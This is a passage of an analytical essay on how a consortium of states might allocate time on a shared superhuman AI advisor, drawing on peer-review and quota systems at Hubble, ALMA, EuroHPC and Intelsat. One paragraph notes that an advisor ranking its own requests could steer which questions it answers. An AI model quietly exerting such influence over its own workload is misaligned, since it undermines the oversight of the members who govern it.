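Reid's figures couldn't show why the gap existed. Reviewers might have been biased, or the applicants might have differed in something else that affects success, such as seniority.

In *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk (2020) analysed 15,545 applications from 16 rounds to see what happened when STScI hid applicants' names from reviewers. Before the change, male reviewers gave worse grades to applications led by women than to those led by men, and anonymity reduced the difference. In the first anonymous round, 8.7 per cent of applications led by women succeeded, compared with 8.0 per cent of those led by men.

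This evidence is encouraging but thin. STScI approved only 40 requests in that round, so moving one award from a woman to a man would have reversed the order. The study also compares one observatory before and after a change, without a similar observatory that kept its old system as a control. Other things could have changed in the same year, including who applied.

Anonymity would also be much harder in a small consortium. The Cycle 34 requests had 672 different lead applicants, and identifying one of them takes about 9.4 bits of information, compared with 2.3 bits for one of five members. If requests came in proportion to the units each member wants, a reviewer who always guessed member A would be right 45 per cent of the time. A question about defending a currency peg would narrow the possibilities further, because some members won't have one.

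Because applicants' names are hidden, Hubble can also relax its rules on conflicts of interest. Panelists step out if they or their close collaborators are involved in a request or a direct competitor to it, but STScI ignores conflicts based only on a panelist working at the same institution as an applicant. A consortium couldn't ignore the equivalent conflict, because a reviewer employed by one state has an interest in that state's requests, and in those of its rivals, even without knowing anyone involved.

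Hubble's practice of freezing the ranking before revealing names would still be useful, because it would give reviewers little chance to change their rankings out of loyalty. They could rank the questions, then learn who had asked them and tell the director if, say, a member seemed unable to act on the answer.

### The growing load on reviewers

For Cycle 34, STScI recruited 94 discussion panelists and 112 external reviewers. A discussion panelist typically grades 25 to 40 requests. STScI estimates that each takes 30 to 45 minutes, so a panelist spends roughly 12 to 30 hours grading before the panel meets. If each of the 884 requests had four or five readers, reading took very roughly 2,000 to 3,000 hours in total. The discussion panels met for four six-hour days, which added about 2,250 hours. On these figures, reading and meetings together took well over an hour and a half of expert time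 for each available orbit, not counting the executive committee's time.

The load is even larger at Webb. Cowing (2026), in *STScI Announces the JWST Cycle 5 General Observer Program*, reports that STScI received 2,855 requests and selected 254 programmes, about one in eleven. Of these, 225 were observing programmes, which got 8,009 hours of the telescope's main time. There were more than five requests for each of the 552 committee members, and each request needs several readers. Cowing (2025), in *STScI Announces The JWST Cycle 4 General Observer Program*, reported 2,377 requests a year earlier. The number of requests therefore rose by 20 per cent in one year, and it is hard to recruit volunteers that quickly.

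Cheap writing tools could make this worse. In a simple model, a committee approves $K$ requests, each worth $V$ to its applicant, and a request costs $w$ to write. If $n$ applicants have equal chances, each one's expected gain is $KV/n$. People keep applying until that gain falls to the cost of writing, which happens at

$$n = \frac{KV}{w}.$$

If AI halves the effort of writing a request, the number of requests doubles. Applicants spend as much effort in total as before and receive no more telescope time, but reviewers have twice as much to read. The effect would be smaller in practice, because real applicants don't have equal chances and some have only one good idea a year. A consortium of governments with large staffs should still expect something like it.

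In its notice of the Cycle 34 call, NASA drew applicants' attention to the cycle's new policy on generative AI. Reviewers may not use generative AI for any part of the review, and they must judge the science instead of the quality of the English. A ban on AI writing help would therefore do little for applicants with good ideas and poor English, and rich consortium members could still hire people to polish their requests. A limit on the number of requests per member would address the volume of requests more directly.

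### How computing centres match the review to the request

The US Department of Energy allocates up to 60 per cent of the time on its leading research supercomputers through a yearly competition called INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). The machines are at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Panels of scientists judge whether the research matters, and computing staff judge whether the team's software can make good use of such a large machine. Even an important project should fail the second test if it would run just as well on a university cluster. The competition opens in spring, and successful teams usually start computing the following January.

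EuroHPC, the body through which the European Union and participating states buy supercomputers, reviews larger requests more thoroughly. Small requests for time to test or adapt software get mainly a technical check and an answer within weeks. The largest requests go through full scientific review, which can take up to six months. This process applies to the EU's share of each machine's time, and the states that helped pay for the machine control the rest.

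A consortium would have a strong reason to copy the tiers, because its reviewers might be the same scarce experts who check the advisor's answers. Let members request $D$ units in requests of average size $s$, and let $k$ reviewers spend $t$ hours on each. Review then takes

$$\frac{D\,k\,t}{s}$$

hours. In the example consortium, $D$ is 2,000. With five reviewers at 40 minutes each, a typical size of 20 units means 100 requests and 333 hours of review, equivalent to a third of the quarter's capacity. At 5 units, review would take 1,333 hours and leave nobody to check any answers. At 200 units it would take only 33.

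Full panels therefore make sense for major studies but are far too elaborate for quick questions. One staff member could approve any request below perhaps 20 units in a few minutes, with a quarterly cap on how many units each member may use this way. Without the cap, members would split large studies into small requests to avoid the panel.

Full review is also slow. Hubble applicants waited more than three months for a decision in Cycle 34, and STScI's *Tools To Help with Proposals* gives 1 November as the start of observing, six and a half months after the deadline. Observatories handle urgent work mainly through time that the director controls, and a consortium with quarterly panels would need a similar arrangement.

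### Judging a question before anyone knows the answer

Hubble's reviewers grade a proposal's potential for important results without knowing what the telescope will find. They base their grades on what is known about the object and the instrument. Reviewers of questions for an advisor better than any human expert would have less to go on, because the best answers might be ones they couldn't have imagined.

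They could still ask what the member would do with the answer. Decision theorists define the value of information as the improvement in the expected result when someone can choose after learning the answer. If $a$ is an action and $u(a)$ is how good its result is, the value of an answer is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a)\mid \text{answer}\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a)\big].$$

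Suppose a finance ministry plans to keep its currency peg, but sees a 20 per cent chance that the advisor will recommend dropping it. If following that advice would save $5 billion, the question is worth $1 billion. But the question is worth nothing to the ministry, however important the subject, if it would keep the peg regardless of the advice. A good request form would therefore have applicants describe what they would do after each plausible answer.

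The ministry supplies both numbers itself, and nobody can check a stated probability of 20 per cent from one case. Over several years, staff could compare how often a member expected to change its mind with how often it did, which would at least expose habitual exaggeration. This wouldn't help with questions that look dull until they are answered, which a panel would probably undervalue.

Of Hubble's three criteria, suitability would transfer best. Staff could first give a question to a cheaper AI model or an ordinary expert, and send it to the shared advisor only if the answer was inadequate. They wouldn't have to predict what the advisor would find, but they would need to recognise a poor answer.

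Wider impact makes up a third of a Hubble grade, and the natural equivalent for a consortium is how useful the answer would be to other members. A question that a member insists on keeping secret would get the worst grade, 5, on this criterion. Even with perfect grades of 1 on the other two, it would average 2.33 and lose to an open question with three 2s. Some members might welcome this as a penalty for secrecy, but it would push their most sensitive questions to the bottom of the list.

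### When the question itself is secret

Peer review requires people to read requests. A Hubble discussion panel has about a dozen members, and most of them read every request that passes the first cut. Peeples instructs them never to discuss the deliberations and to delete the files afterwards. These rules are probably enough in astronomy, where the main danger is that a competitor takes an idea.

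A leaked question could do much more damage. If traders learn that a finance ministry has asked whether to abandon its currency peg, they may sell the currency before the advisor answers. The leak would harm the member even if the panel rejected its request, so the member might decide not to ask.

No system could hide a question from everyone, because someone has to check the answer. The consortium would aim to add as few readers as possible.

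The panel could use reviewers with security clearances. But each state trusts its own vetting, and Hubble's rules on competitors would require many reviewers to leave the room. If the panel had two reviewers from each of the five members, and A and B were rivals, both members' reviewers would have to leave when A submitted a question. The decision would fall to reviewers from C, D and E, which together pay 28 per cent of the budget. Hiring independent reviewers would avoid this, but few people would be both qualified and acceptable to all five governments. Members would learn that small group's tastes and write to suit them.

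The advisor could also rank the requests itself. STScI lists its ban on AI in review among its confidentiality rules, but confidentiality would be less of a concern with a system that the consortium runs internally and that would see the approved questions anyway. However, ranking would let the advisor choose which questions it answers, a form of influence that the safer oracle designs try to avoid. Human reviewers would have to check a sample of its rankings, and members would soon experiment with wording to get higher rankings.

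Sealed summaries would probably be more acceptable. Each member would submit a sealed question with a short summary of its general subject, size, deadline and expected benefit. Reviewers would rank the requests using only the summaries. Once the ranking was fixed, a few auditors would open a random sample of the winning requests and compare each with its summary. Hubble's panels similarly see a team's expertise only at the end.

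Members would be tempted to exaggerate in the summary, so the consortium would need a fine for those it caught. Suppose an exaggeration gains a member $G$ units, the auditors open a share $q$ of the winning requests, and a member they catch loses the gain and pays a fine of $P$ units. Exaggerating doesn't pay if

$$P \ge G\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If auditors open one request in ten, the fine must be at least nine times the gain, so deterring an exaggeration worth 50 units takes a fine of at least 450. That is more capacity than E's contribution buys in two years but less than A's buys in one quarter, and A could also threaten to leave instead of paying. Opening half the requests would reduce the necessary fine to 50 units, but the auditors would then read the secrets in half of the winning requests.

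## Applicants who rank each other's requests at ALMA

Distributed peer review requires every applicant to rank a set of other applicants' requests, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of requests. The drawback is that reviewers compete with the people they judge. Astronomers seem to cope with this fairly well, but rival states might not.

### A reward for agreeing with everyone else

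The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs several large telescopes in Chile, once asked the astronomer Michael Merrifield to assess 113 requests in three weeks. In response, Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed in *Telescope time without tears* that each applicant rank $m$ requests from others in the same field. Applicants who did not submit their rankings by the deadline would lose their own request.

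Merrifield and Saari combine the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century. A reviewer's first choice gets $m-1$ points, the second gets $m-2$, and the last gets none. Organisers then sort the requests by total points into one overall list.

An applicant could try to cheat by ranking strong rivals last. To discourage this, Merrifield and Saari add a reward. They ask reviewers to rank requests as they think the whole community would, and then compare each reviewer's list with the order of the same $m$ requests on the overall list. If reviewer $i$ gives request $j$ rank $r_{ij}$, and its rank among those requests on the overall list is $R_{ij}$, the reviewer's score is

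$$Q_i = 1 - \frac{1}{\lfloor m^2/2 \rfloor}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|r_{ij} - R_{ij}\right|.$$

Perfect agreement scores 1 and an exactly reversed list scores 0. Among 100 requests, organisers might move applicants who score above 0.6 up by as many as ten places and those who score below 0.3 down by as many as ten. Merrifield and Saari consider this harmless because reviewers can't reliably separate requests ranked that close together.

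In a simulation of the scheme, 85 per cent of reviewers were competent, 10 per cent ranked at random and 5 per cent deliberately reversed their lists. The scores separated the three groups fairly well, and removing the worst reviewers improved the final list.

But anyone who reverses a whole list is easy to catch. A more careful cheat would move one strong rival from first to last and rank the other nine requests honestly. That shifts one request by nine places and the other nine by one place each, so $Q = 1 - 18/50 = 0.64$. If the rest of the list matched the consensus, the cheat would still earn the bonus. Someone who ranked ten requests at random would score 0.34 on average, just above the penalty line. The two thresholds were only suggestions, but stricter ones would also penalize many honest reviewers, because they disagree widely with each other.

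The reward also encourages reviewers to follow the majority. Merrifield and Saari acknowledge that it could lead to "conservative mediocrity", and suggest telling all reviewers to favour exciting, speculative work. The US National Science Foundation tried a version with a similar bonus in 2013 but never published a report on the pilot. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) compares the foundation's version to Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges win by guessing whom the other judges will pick. In a consortium, a member who knew that a bank was about to fail would lose points for ranking a question about it higher than the others did.

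### ALMA's procedure

ALMA tried distributed review in a small extra round in 2019 and adopted it for most requests in 2021. That year, over 1,000 reviewers ranked 1,497 requests. No observatory had previously awarded most of its time this way, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022). Since 2022, ALMA has used distributed review for all requests except the largest programmes, such as those that need more than 50 hours on the main array. A committee still reviews those.

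ALMA's *Overview of Distributed Peer Review* sets out the steps for the 2026 round:

1. Each team names one of its members as its reviewer. Software assigns that person ten requests, matched as far as possible to their expertise.
2. The reviewer declares any conflicts of interest, ranks the ten from 1 (strongest) to 10 (weakest) and writes a comment on each. Reviewers had four weeks for this in 2026. If they miss the deadline, ALMA disqualifies their team's request.
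3. In an optional second stage of two weeks, reviewers read the anonymous comments of the other nine people who judged the same request, and may change their own ranks. They don't discuss the requests.
4. ALMA drops each request's worst rank and averages the other nine.
5. It normalises the averages within each scientific category, so that requests from different categories can go on one overall list.

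In symbols, the average for a request with ranks $r_1$ to $r_{10}$ is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{9}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{10} r_j - \max_j r_j\right).$$

ALMA then builds its observing queue from the list, taking account of weather, antenna positions and each region's share of the time. Applicants learn the result in August, about two months after the second stage ends, so the full procedure is too slow for urgent questions. ALMA gives reviewers no bonus for agreeing with the consensus, but it can disqualify the request of anyone who reviews in bad faith.

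Distributed review spreads the work over more people but doesn't reduce the total. In 2019, ALMA's last full year of panels, 158 panelists wrote 10,702 reviews, or about 68 each, and then travelled to a meeting. In 2025, 1,106 reviewers wrote 15,931 reviews, or about 14 each. The number of reviews rose by about half even though ALMA received slightly fewer requests.

It also makes applying more expensive. In the earlier model, the number of requests settled at $KV/w$, the total value of the awards divided by the cost of writing one request. If each applicant must also spend $c$ on reviewing, the number falls to

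$$n = \frac{KV}{w+c}.$$

Suppose a request takes 20 hours to write and ten reviews take 6 hours. If AI halves the writing time, the number of requests rises by 63 per cent instead of doubling, and every new request comes with a reviewer. A survey of the 2019 pilot shows some sign of this effect: 76 of 213 reviewers thought they might submit fewer requests if each one obliged them to review ten others (Carpenter, Donovan Meyer and colleagues, 2020, *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 7 Supplemental Call*). Submissions to ALMA's main round have since stayed at roughly 1,600 to 1,700 a year, but ALMA was also encouraging more ambitious requests, so the review system may not be the reason.

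### Do applicants judge differently from panels?

*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares review by panels with review by applicants, using over 20,000 requests and 160,000 reviews from 13 rounds. Panels judged the rounds from 2011 to 2019, and applicants judged most requests from 2021 to 2025. The broad patterns were much the same. North American and European requests ranked above average under both systems, men and women did about equally well, and the top 15 per cent of requests covered a similar range of topics.

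The clearest change affected people who had applied in every round. Panels had ranked their requests above average. ALMA says in its summary of the study that this advantage is gone, but the paper says only that it has shrunk. Dual-anonymous review began in the same round as distributed review, so the study can't separate their effects. The timing suggests that anonymity mattered more, because the advantage began to shrink in 2019, when panels were still judging but ALMA had shuffled the names on each request to hide who led the team.

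East Asian applicants have done steadily better since the second round of distributed review. Carpenter and Corvillón suggest these applicants may have learned what a strong request looks like by reading other people's. If so, a small consortium member might benefit in the same way. However, Chilean applicants read just as many requests and didn't improve.

Reviewers disagree a lot under either system. About 26 per cent of requests in the distributed rounds received both a 1 and a 10. The figure would be 41 per cent if ten reviewers ranked at random, so reviewers agree on quality only a little. Two reviewers who had read the same pair of requests put them in the same order 56 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

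Before they met, panelists disagreed almost as much as distributed reviewers. To compare the systems, Carpenter and Corvillón converted old panel scores into simulated ranks from 1 to 10. The typical spread was 2.59 places before discussion and 2.40 afterwards, against 2.63 under distributed review. After discussion, 17 per cent of requests in the simulation still got ranks at both extremes. Discussion raised agreement on pairs to between 63 and 71 per cent, but panelists may just have persuaded each other, and another panel might have settled on a different order.

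Averaging helps considerably. Suppose the grades of any two reviewers have a correlation of $\rho$ and are roughly normally distributed. The reviewers will then put a pair of requests in the same order with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so agreement of 56.5 per cent implies that $\rho$ is about 0.2. If two separate groups of $k$ reviewers judge the same requests, the correlation between their average grades is

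$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

For groups of ten this is about 0.71, and for groups of four it is 0.5. In the five-member consortium, only four other members could judge each request. Each member could send several reviewers, but they would add less than independent reviewers if they followed the same instructions from their government.

ESO came closer to a controlled experiment by having applicants and its regular committee judge the same requests. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which involved 172 volunteer applicants and had no effect on the real allocation. Eight other volunteers reviewed each volunteer's request. Within each system, two groups of three reviewers agreed on about 40 per cent of the top quarter of requests, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.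 By this measure, the volunteers were as consistent as the committee was before its meeting.

However, the two systems often chose different requests. Before its meeting, the committee's top quarter included 37 per cent of the requests that the volunteers had put in theirs. After the meeting, it included only 26 per cent, about what chance would give. The 26 per cent figure comes from just 136 requests, and Kerzendorf and colleagues warn that it is very noisy, but it suggests that the meeting moved the committee's ranking further from the volunteers'. Nobody knows whether the meeting improved the ranking, because neither the ESO nor the ALMA study tracked discoveries from the approved observations. Disagreement on this scale is also an argument for drawing lots among borderline requests.

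### Pushing a rival down the list

Suppose ten honest reviewers give a request the ranks 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. ALMA drops one of the 5s and averages the rest. A few dishonest ranks would change that average as follows.

| Change | Plain average | ALMA's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 3.67 |
| One reviewer gives 10 instead of 3 | 4.50 | 3.89 |
| Two reviewers give 10 instead of 3 | 5.20 | 4.67 |
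| One reviewer gives 1 instead of 5 | 3.40 | 3.22 |

Dropping the worst rank protects a request well against one hostile reviewer, because ALMA discards the false 10, but much less well against two, because the second 10 still counts. At ALMA's level of agreement, a request on the edge of the top 15 per cent, roughly the approval line, would fall to very roughly the 19th percentile with one hostile reviewer and the 35th with two. The rule doesn't limit favours. A friend who gives a 1 instead of a 5 improves the request's average rank by 0.44, twice as much as one enemy can worsen it.

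An ALMA reviewer has little to gain from sabotaging rivals. Each reviewer sees ten of about 1,600 requests, so even perfect sabotage would lift their own request by ten places at most. Two reviewers conspiring against a particular request would also both have to be assigned it. If ALMA assigned requests at random, the chance of this would be about one in 28,000. Matching by expertise raises the chance, which would be about one in 26 in a specialty with only 50 requests.

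In a five-member consortium, any two members would judge every request from the other three. Their officials already meet regularly, and the same members return each quarter, so one can repay a favour or punish a broken promise. Members could often guess from a question's subject who had asked it. ALMA can threaten to disqualify an applicant who cheats, but a consortium might hesitate to disqualify a member that pays 52 per cent of its budget.

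ALMA's rule of one reviewer per request would make matters worse. If requests average 20 units, the five members submit 100 in a quarter, and 45 come from A. Suppose each request needs ten reviews and nobody reviews their own state's requests. A's 45 reviewers then write 450 reviews, all of the other members' requests. Those 55 requests need only 550 reviews, so A would write 82 per cent of them, and dropping one bad rank would not prevent this. The consortium could instead give each member a single ranking, however many requests it submits. Every request would then have four ranks, and dropping the worst would guard against one hostile member but not two.

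Distributed review would also show each request to the asker's rivals. In the survey of ALMA's 2019 pilot, 27 per cent of applicants were more worried about confidentiality under distributed review, while 7 per cent were more worried under panels. Sealed summaries would help only partly, since they still reveal the topic.

There is little direct evidence on how often people rank strategically. Merrifield and Saari only simulated it, and ESO's volunteers had nothing to gain by it because their rankings didn't affect anyone's telescope time. Carpenter and Corvillón didn't test for it, but they found that applicants agreed with each other about as often as panelists did before discussion. Widespread sabotage would probably have reduced that agreement, though a few cheats could easily go unnoticed. Aziz and colleagues cite research showing that people do not answer truthfully in Keynesian beauty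 contests. Governments with more at stake than telescope time may be more tempted to rank strategically.

### Selection rules that remove the motive

A consortium could make cheating useless instead of trying to catch cheats. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) calls a rule impartial if an applicant's chance of selection doesn't depend on the scores it gives to others. A rule that just picks the requests with the best scores isn't impartial, because an applicant near the cut-off can gain by marking down the requests just above it. Merrifield and Saari's bonus deliberately makes an applicant's position depend on its own rankings, and *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) notes that this makes it very hard to prove anything about the incentives.

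Alon, Fischer and colleagues (*Sum of Us*, 2009) showed that an impartial rule must involve some chance, or it will sometimes pass over the only applicant with any votes. Their proof works for any number of applicants and places, but three applicants and two places are enough to see why.

Suppose only the first and second applicants can vote, and each either votes for the third or abstains. That gives four voting patterns with two winners each, or eight wins in total. The first applicant's vote can't affect whether they win, so they win in an even number of patterns. The same is true of the second applicant, so the third must also win in an even number. A sensible rule picks the third applicant in the three patterns where they get the only votes, so they must also win in the fourth, when nobody votes. By the same argument, the first and second applicants must also win when nobody votes, but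 there are only two places.

Alon and colleagues solve this by splitting the applicants into groups at random. Each group gets a fixed number of places, and only reviewers from other groups decide who fills them. Reviewers cannot help their own requests, because they never judge anyone competing for the same places. With two groups, the winners' expected total of votes is at least a quarter of the best possible total. As the number of places grows, the guarantee approaches the best possible total, provided the organisers also use more groups.

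The average loss is much smaller than that worst case. Suppose reviewers judge perfectly and half the requests can win. If eight requests are divided into two groups and the best four are split unevenly, the weaker group has to fill its quota with a request outside the best four. On average, about 0.5 requests from the best four lose out this way. With 100 requests, about two of the best 50 lose out.

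Aziz and colleagues reduce the loss further with Exact Dollar Partition, which lets reviewers influence how many places each of the other groups gets:

1. Each reviewer divides one point among several requests, all from other groups.
2. Each group's share of the points determines its share of the places.
3. A weighted draw rounds these shares to whole numbers.
4. The requests with the most points in each group fill its places.

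In their example, eight applicants in four groups compete for five places, and the groups earn 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55 places. One group, most likely the fourth, therefore gets two places, and the others get one each. Reviewers can't gain by changing how they divide their points, because all the points go to other groups. In simulations by Aziz and colleagues, this rule selected more of the best applicants than any other impartial rule they tested.

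One of the rules they tested was Credible Subset, which Kurokawa and colleagues designed for cases where each reviewer reads only a few requests. It starts with the $k$ highest-scoring applicants and adds a set $P$ of others who would have made the top $k$ if their own scores for other people hadn't counted. It then draws $k$ winners at random from this enlarged group with probability $(k+|P|)/(k+m)$, where $m$ is the number of requests each person reviews. Otherwise nobody wins. Every applicant in the enlarged group therefore has the same chance:

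$$\frac{k+|P|}{k+m}\times\frac{k}{k+|P|} = \frac{k}{k+m}.$$

Applicants can't get into the group by lying, and lying doesn't change their odds once they are in it. The drawback is a chance of up to $m/(k+m)$ that a round ends with no awards. With ALMA's roughly 250 awards and ten reviews each, that chance is at most 3.8 per cent, but such a round would leave the regular observing programme empty. With 50 awards, the chance could be as high as 17 per cent.

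These guarantees assume that applicants care only about their own success. A state may also want to deny its rival an answer, and under any of these rules it could rank the rival's request last without hurting its own chances. Allies could also trade favours. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule that resists every coalition can guarantee hardly more than a random draw. With 100 requests and 50 places, such a rule could guarantee at most 50.5 per cent of the best possible total, compared with 50 per cent for a draw.

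The groups would also have to follow national lines. If the consortium split A's 45 requests between two groups, A's reviewers in one group could mark down the requests competing with A's in the other. The simplest way to avoid this is to make each member its own group with a fixed number of places, and let the other members decide which of its requests fill them. A hostile reviewer could then influence which of a rival's requests succeeded but not how many. The consortium would sometimes turn down a good request from a member with a full quota and approve a weaker one from a member with places left. Its members would also still have to agree on the quotas.

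## Shares fixed by what each member pays

A contribution-weighted share gives each member a fraction of the resource in proportion to what it pays or supplies. Members already know what they pay, so a share based on payment is easy to calculate and fairly easy to defend. ALMA combines contribution-weighted shares with its single ranked list, and EuroHPC uses them to divide time on its supercomputers.

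### ALMA's regional quotas

Europe (through ESO), North America and East Asia pay for ALMA. Chile provides the site and gets 10 per cent of the observing time. The three partners divide the rest in the ratio 3:3:2, so Europe and North America get 33.75 per cent each and East Asia gets 22.5 per cent.

Reviewers rank requests from every region together before the quotas are applied. The Joint ALMA Observatory published these hours for the main array in the 2026 round. The last column is a calculation of what each region would get if ALMA divided the 4,300 hours in proportion to demand.

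| Region | Hours offered | Hours requested | Oversubscription | Division by demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,451 | 14,753 | 10.2 | 1,693 |
| North America | 1,451 | 11,165 | 7.7 | 1,281 |
| East Asia | 968 | 7,799 | 8.1 | 895 |
| Chile | 430 | 2,233 | 5.2 | 256 |
| Elsewhere | no quota | 1,523 | – | 175 |

Under division by demand, Europe would gain 242 hours and Chile would lose 174.

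ALMA gives each successful request a grade of A, B or C, which sets its priority at the telescope. ALMA's user policies (2024) base the grade on scientific rank, the balance between regions and how easily the observation fits the schedule. Once higher-ranked requests have used up Europe's hours, ALMA passes over the next European request in favor of lower-ranked ones from regions with hours left.

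The table gives a rough idea of how much the cut-offs differ. If requests from every region were equally good, a region with $H$ hours and requests for $D$ hours could approve about the top $H/D$ of its requests. That is 9.8 per cent for Europe, 12.4 for East Asia, 13.0 for North America and 19.3 for Chile. If 1,000 requests from all regions were ranked together, a European request in 150th place would miss out even though a Chilean one in 180th place would get time.

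A request can also lose to a lower-ranked one from its own region. ALMA moves its antennas between compact and spread-out layouts, and too many good requests may need the same layout or the same part of the sky. A consortium would have this problem if its ten best questions all needed the same epidemiologist to check the answers.

The quotas probably do only modest harm to the science. Europe's 242 hours are less than 6 per cent of the total, and many of the requests that change places are near the cut-offs, where ALMA's reviewers can barely tell them apart. But reviewers have tended to rank European requests above average, so allocating time by merit alone would probably give Europe more than 1,693 hours.

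### Keeping the shares in balance

Some observing time has to go to people outside the partnership. All of ALMA's regions contribute hours for astronomers from elsewhere, so no single partner has to supply them all. A consortium could handle questions from non-members the same way.

The guaranteed time for teams that help develop ALMA comes only out of Europe's share, and their projects still go through peer review, according to *Science Committee Response to the March 2026 ASAC Report* (Ray, 2026). If Europe gives its own institutes too much guaranteed time, other European astronomers lose time, not astronomers in Japan or Canada.

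Observing time never matches the quotas exactly, because weather and breakdowns affect some projects more than others. ALMA therefore aims to give each region its proper share over a two-year period. *ASAC Fall 2025 Report* (Milam, 2025) welcomed measures to correct small imbalances that had built up over the years. It also recommended tracking how much of each region's time goes to projects that ALMA finishes, since a region could receive all its hours and still have many half-finished observations. The equivalent for an advisor would be to count checked answers as well as units used.

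The regions give final approval to the results. If a consortium required every member's representative to approve the full list of questions, rivals would see each other's questions, and any member could delay the list.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom are the main funders of the Institut Laue-Langevin, a neutron source in Grenoble, and other countries pay for access. Scientists rank the experiments on merit, and the institute keeps each country's beam time roughly in line with what that country pays.

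Small shares are hard to balance over short periods. If a typical question takes 20 advisor units, member E's 50 units a quarter cover two and a half questions. Over two years E has 400 units, enough for 20 questions, so rounding matters much less.

A two-year balance also lets members borrow. Suppose E has an epidemic and needs 250 units this quarter. It could take them now and have about 21 units a quarter for the rest of the two years. But if A borrowed enough to meet its whole request of 900, the other four members would share 100 units instead of 480. A limit of 200 borrowed units a quarter across the whole consortium would cover E's epidemic and delay only about a fifth of the other members' work. The consortium would also need a way to collect from a member that borrowed heavily and then left.

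Members won't always use their full shares. The simplest rule is to offer any leftover to the others in proportion to their payments. If member $i$ pays $p_i$ per cent and requests $r_i$ units, it receives

$$x_i = \min(r_i, \lambda p_i),$$

where the consortium chooses $\lambda$ so that the grants add up to the available capacity. In the example consortium, every member wants more than its share, so $\lambda$ is 10 units per percentage point. If D needed only 30 units one quarter, $\lambda$ would rise to about 10.5, and A would get 548 units, B 211, C 158 and E 53. None of them could get more by exaggerating, because a request affects the result only if it is below the member's limit.

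### How EuroHPC divides its supercomputers

EuroHPC divides each supercomputer's time among its funders in proportion to what they paid. The European Union's share is usually between 35 and 50 per cent, and the participating states that paid the rest of the cost divide the remaining time. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) limits the Union's contribution to half of EuroHPC's total budget commitments, so the other members must together contribute at least as much as the Union.

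Researchers compete across borders for the Union's share of the machine's time, but each state decides who uses its own share. A state can therefore run a project without asking reviewers from other states to rank it.

This division would suit a shared advisor, because a member could keep its most sensitive questions within its own share and send the rest to open competition. Suppose the five members in the example divided half the capacity by payment and put the other half into a common pool. If reviewers found all the questions equally good, each member would receive part of the pool in proportion to its requests. A would get 485 units in total, B 200, C 150, D 77.5 and E 87.5. Compared with a pure payment rule, A would get 35 fewer units and E would get 75 per cent more. The drawback is that nobody would check whether a member used its own share well.

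The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended EuroHPC's rules to cover AI gigafactories, which are data centres with at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the best of EuroHPC's existing AI sites (AI factories). Other members must at least match any additional Union money for gigafactories, and a state must commit to funding its part of any gigafactory on its territory before the call for bids opens. The EU opened a call for seven gigafactories in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

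The amendment also encourages states to lend EuroHPC any free and uncommitted time on their AI factories and gigafactories. EuroHPC is to use this time mainly for research and innovation by start-ups and other small firms. The lending is voluntary and doesn't count as a contribution in money or in kind.

A state that lends time therefore can't claim a larger share elsewhere in return. This avoids arguments over what the time is worth, but gives states little reason to lend any when computing is scarce. A consortium doing the same would be asking B to give up some of its units for nothing while it still had 200 units' worth of unanswered questions.

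### Intelsat charged members according to use

The satellite organisation Intelsat did the reverse, setting each member's share of the investment by its share of the traffic under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973. It adjusted the shares as traffic changed, so a country that used the satellites more also had to invest more. The United States had started with about 61 per cent under the interim arrangements of 1964, and its share fell as other countries' traffic grew.

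Suppose the example consortium granted requests in proportion to their size and then billed members by use. A would pay 45 per cent of the budget instead of 52, and E would pay 12.5 per cent instead of 5. Members would gain much less by exaggerating their requests. If A doubled its request, it would get 621 units, as before, but it would also pay 62 per cent of the budget.

This worked for satellites because when traffic grew, members invested more and Intelsat launched another one. A consortium could buy more computing in the same way, but it might not find more people qualified to check answers. Charging by use would then change who paid without shortening the queue. E might also avoid asking for help in an epidemic because it couldn't afford the bill.

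Tying investment to use raises another problem if votes follow investment, because a rich member could gain control by asking questions it didn't much need. Intelsat limited this by capping each member's share of the board's votes at 40 per cent.

### Applying through the easier region

Fixed quotas give applicants an incentive to apply from wherever there is the least competition. At ALMA that is Chile, where applicants request about half as many hours per available hour as in Europe. If 1,650 hours of European requests moved to Chile's quota, both regions would have about 9.0 requested hours for each available hour. European applicants would face slightly less competition than before, while Chilean applicants would face nearly twice as much.

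ALMA has several rules against this. Astronomers with posts in two regions should apply through the one where they spend most of their time, and can't use both in the same round. Members of one team can't submit the same request through different regions. If they try, ALMA considers only the first version. Deliberately using a false affiliation can bring sanctions against the astronomer's projects.

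Chile also restricts who can use its share as host. According to the Sociedad Chilena de Astronomía's *Eligibility rules for the use of Chilean telescope time*, the share is for astronomers who work at Chilean institutions. The Department of Astronomy of the University of Chile, which manages Chilean time on various telescopes, similarly defines a Chilean astronomer by residence. Just adding a Chilean address to a request isn't enough, but a European can qualify by moving to a job in Santiago, which is presumably the kind of effect Chile wants.

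Mixed teams are harder to police. A European group with a genuine Chilean collaborator could make that person the leader, and ALMA would have trouble proving that anyone else had designed the project. But Europe's oversubscription is still about twice Chile's, as it was in the round four years earlier, when the figures were 7.6 and 3.7, according to Allegro's *Time requested by Cycle*. If astronomers could easily change regions, the two figures should have moved closer together.

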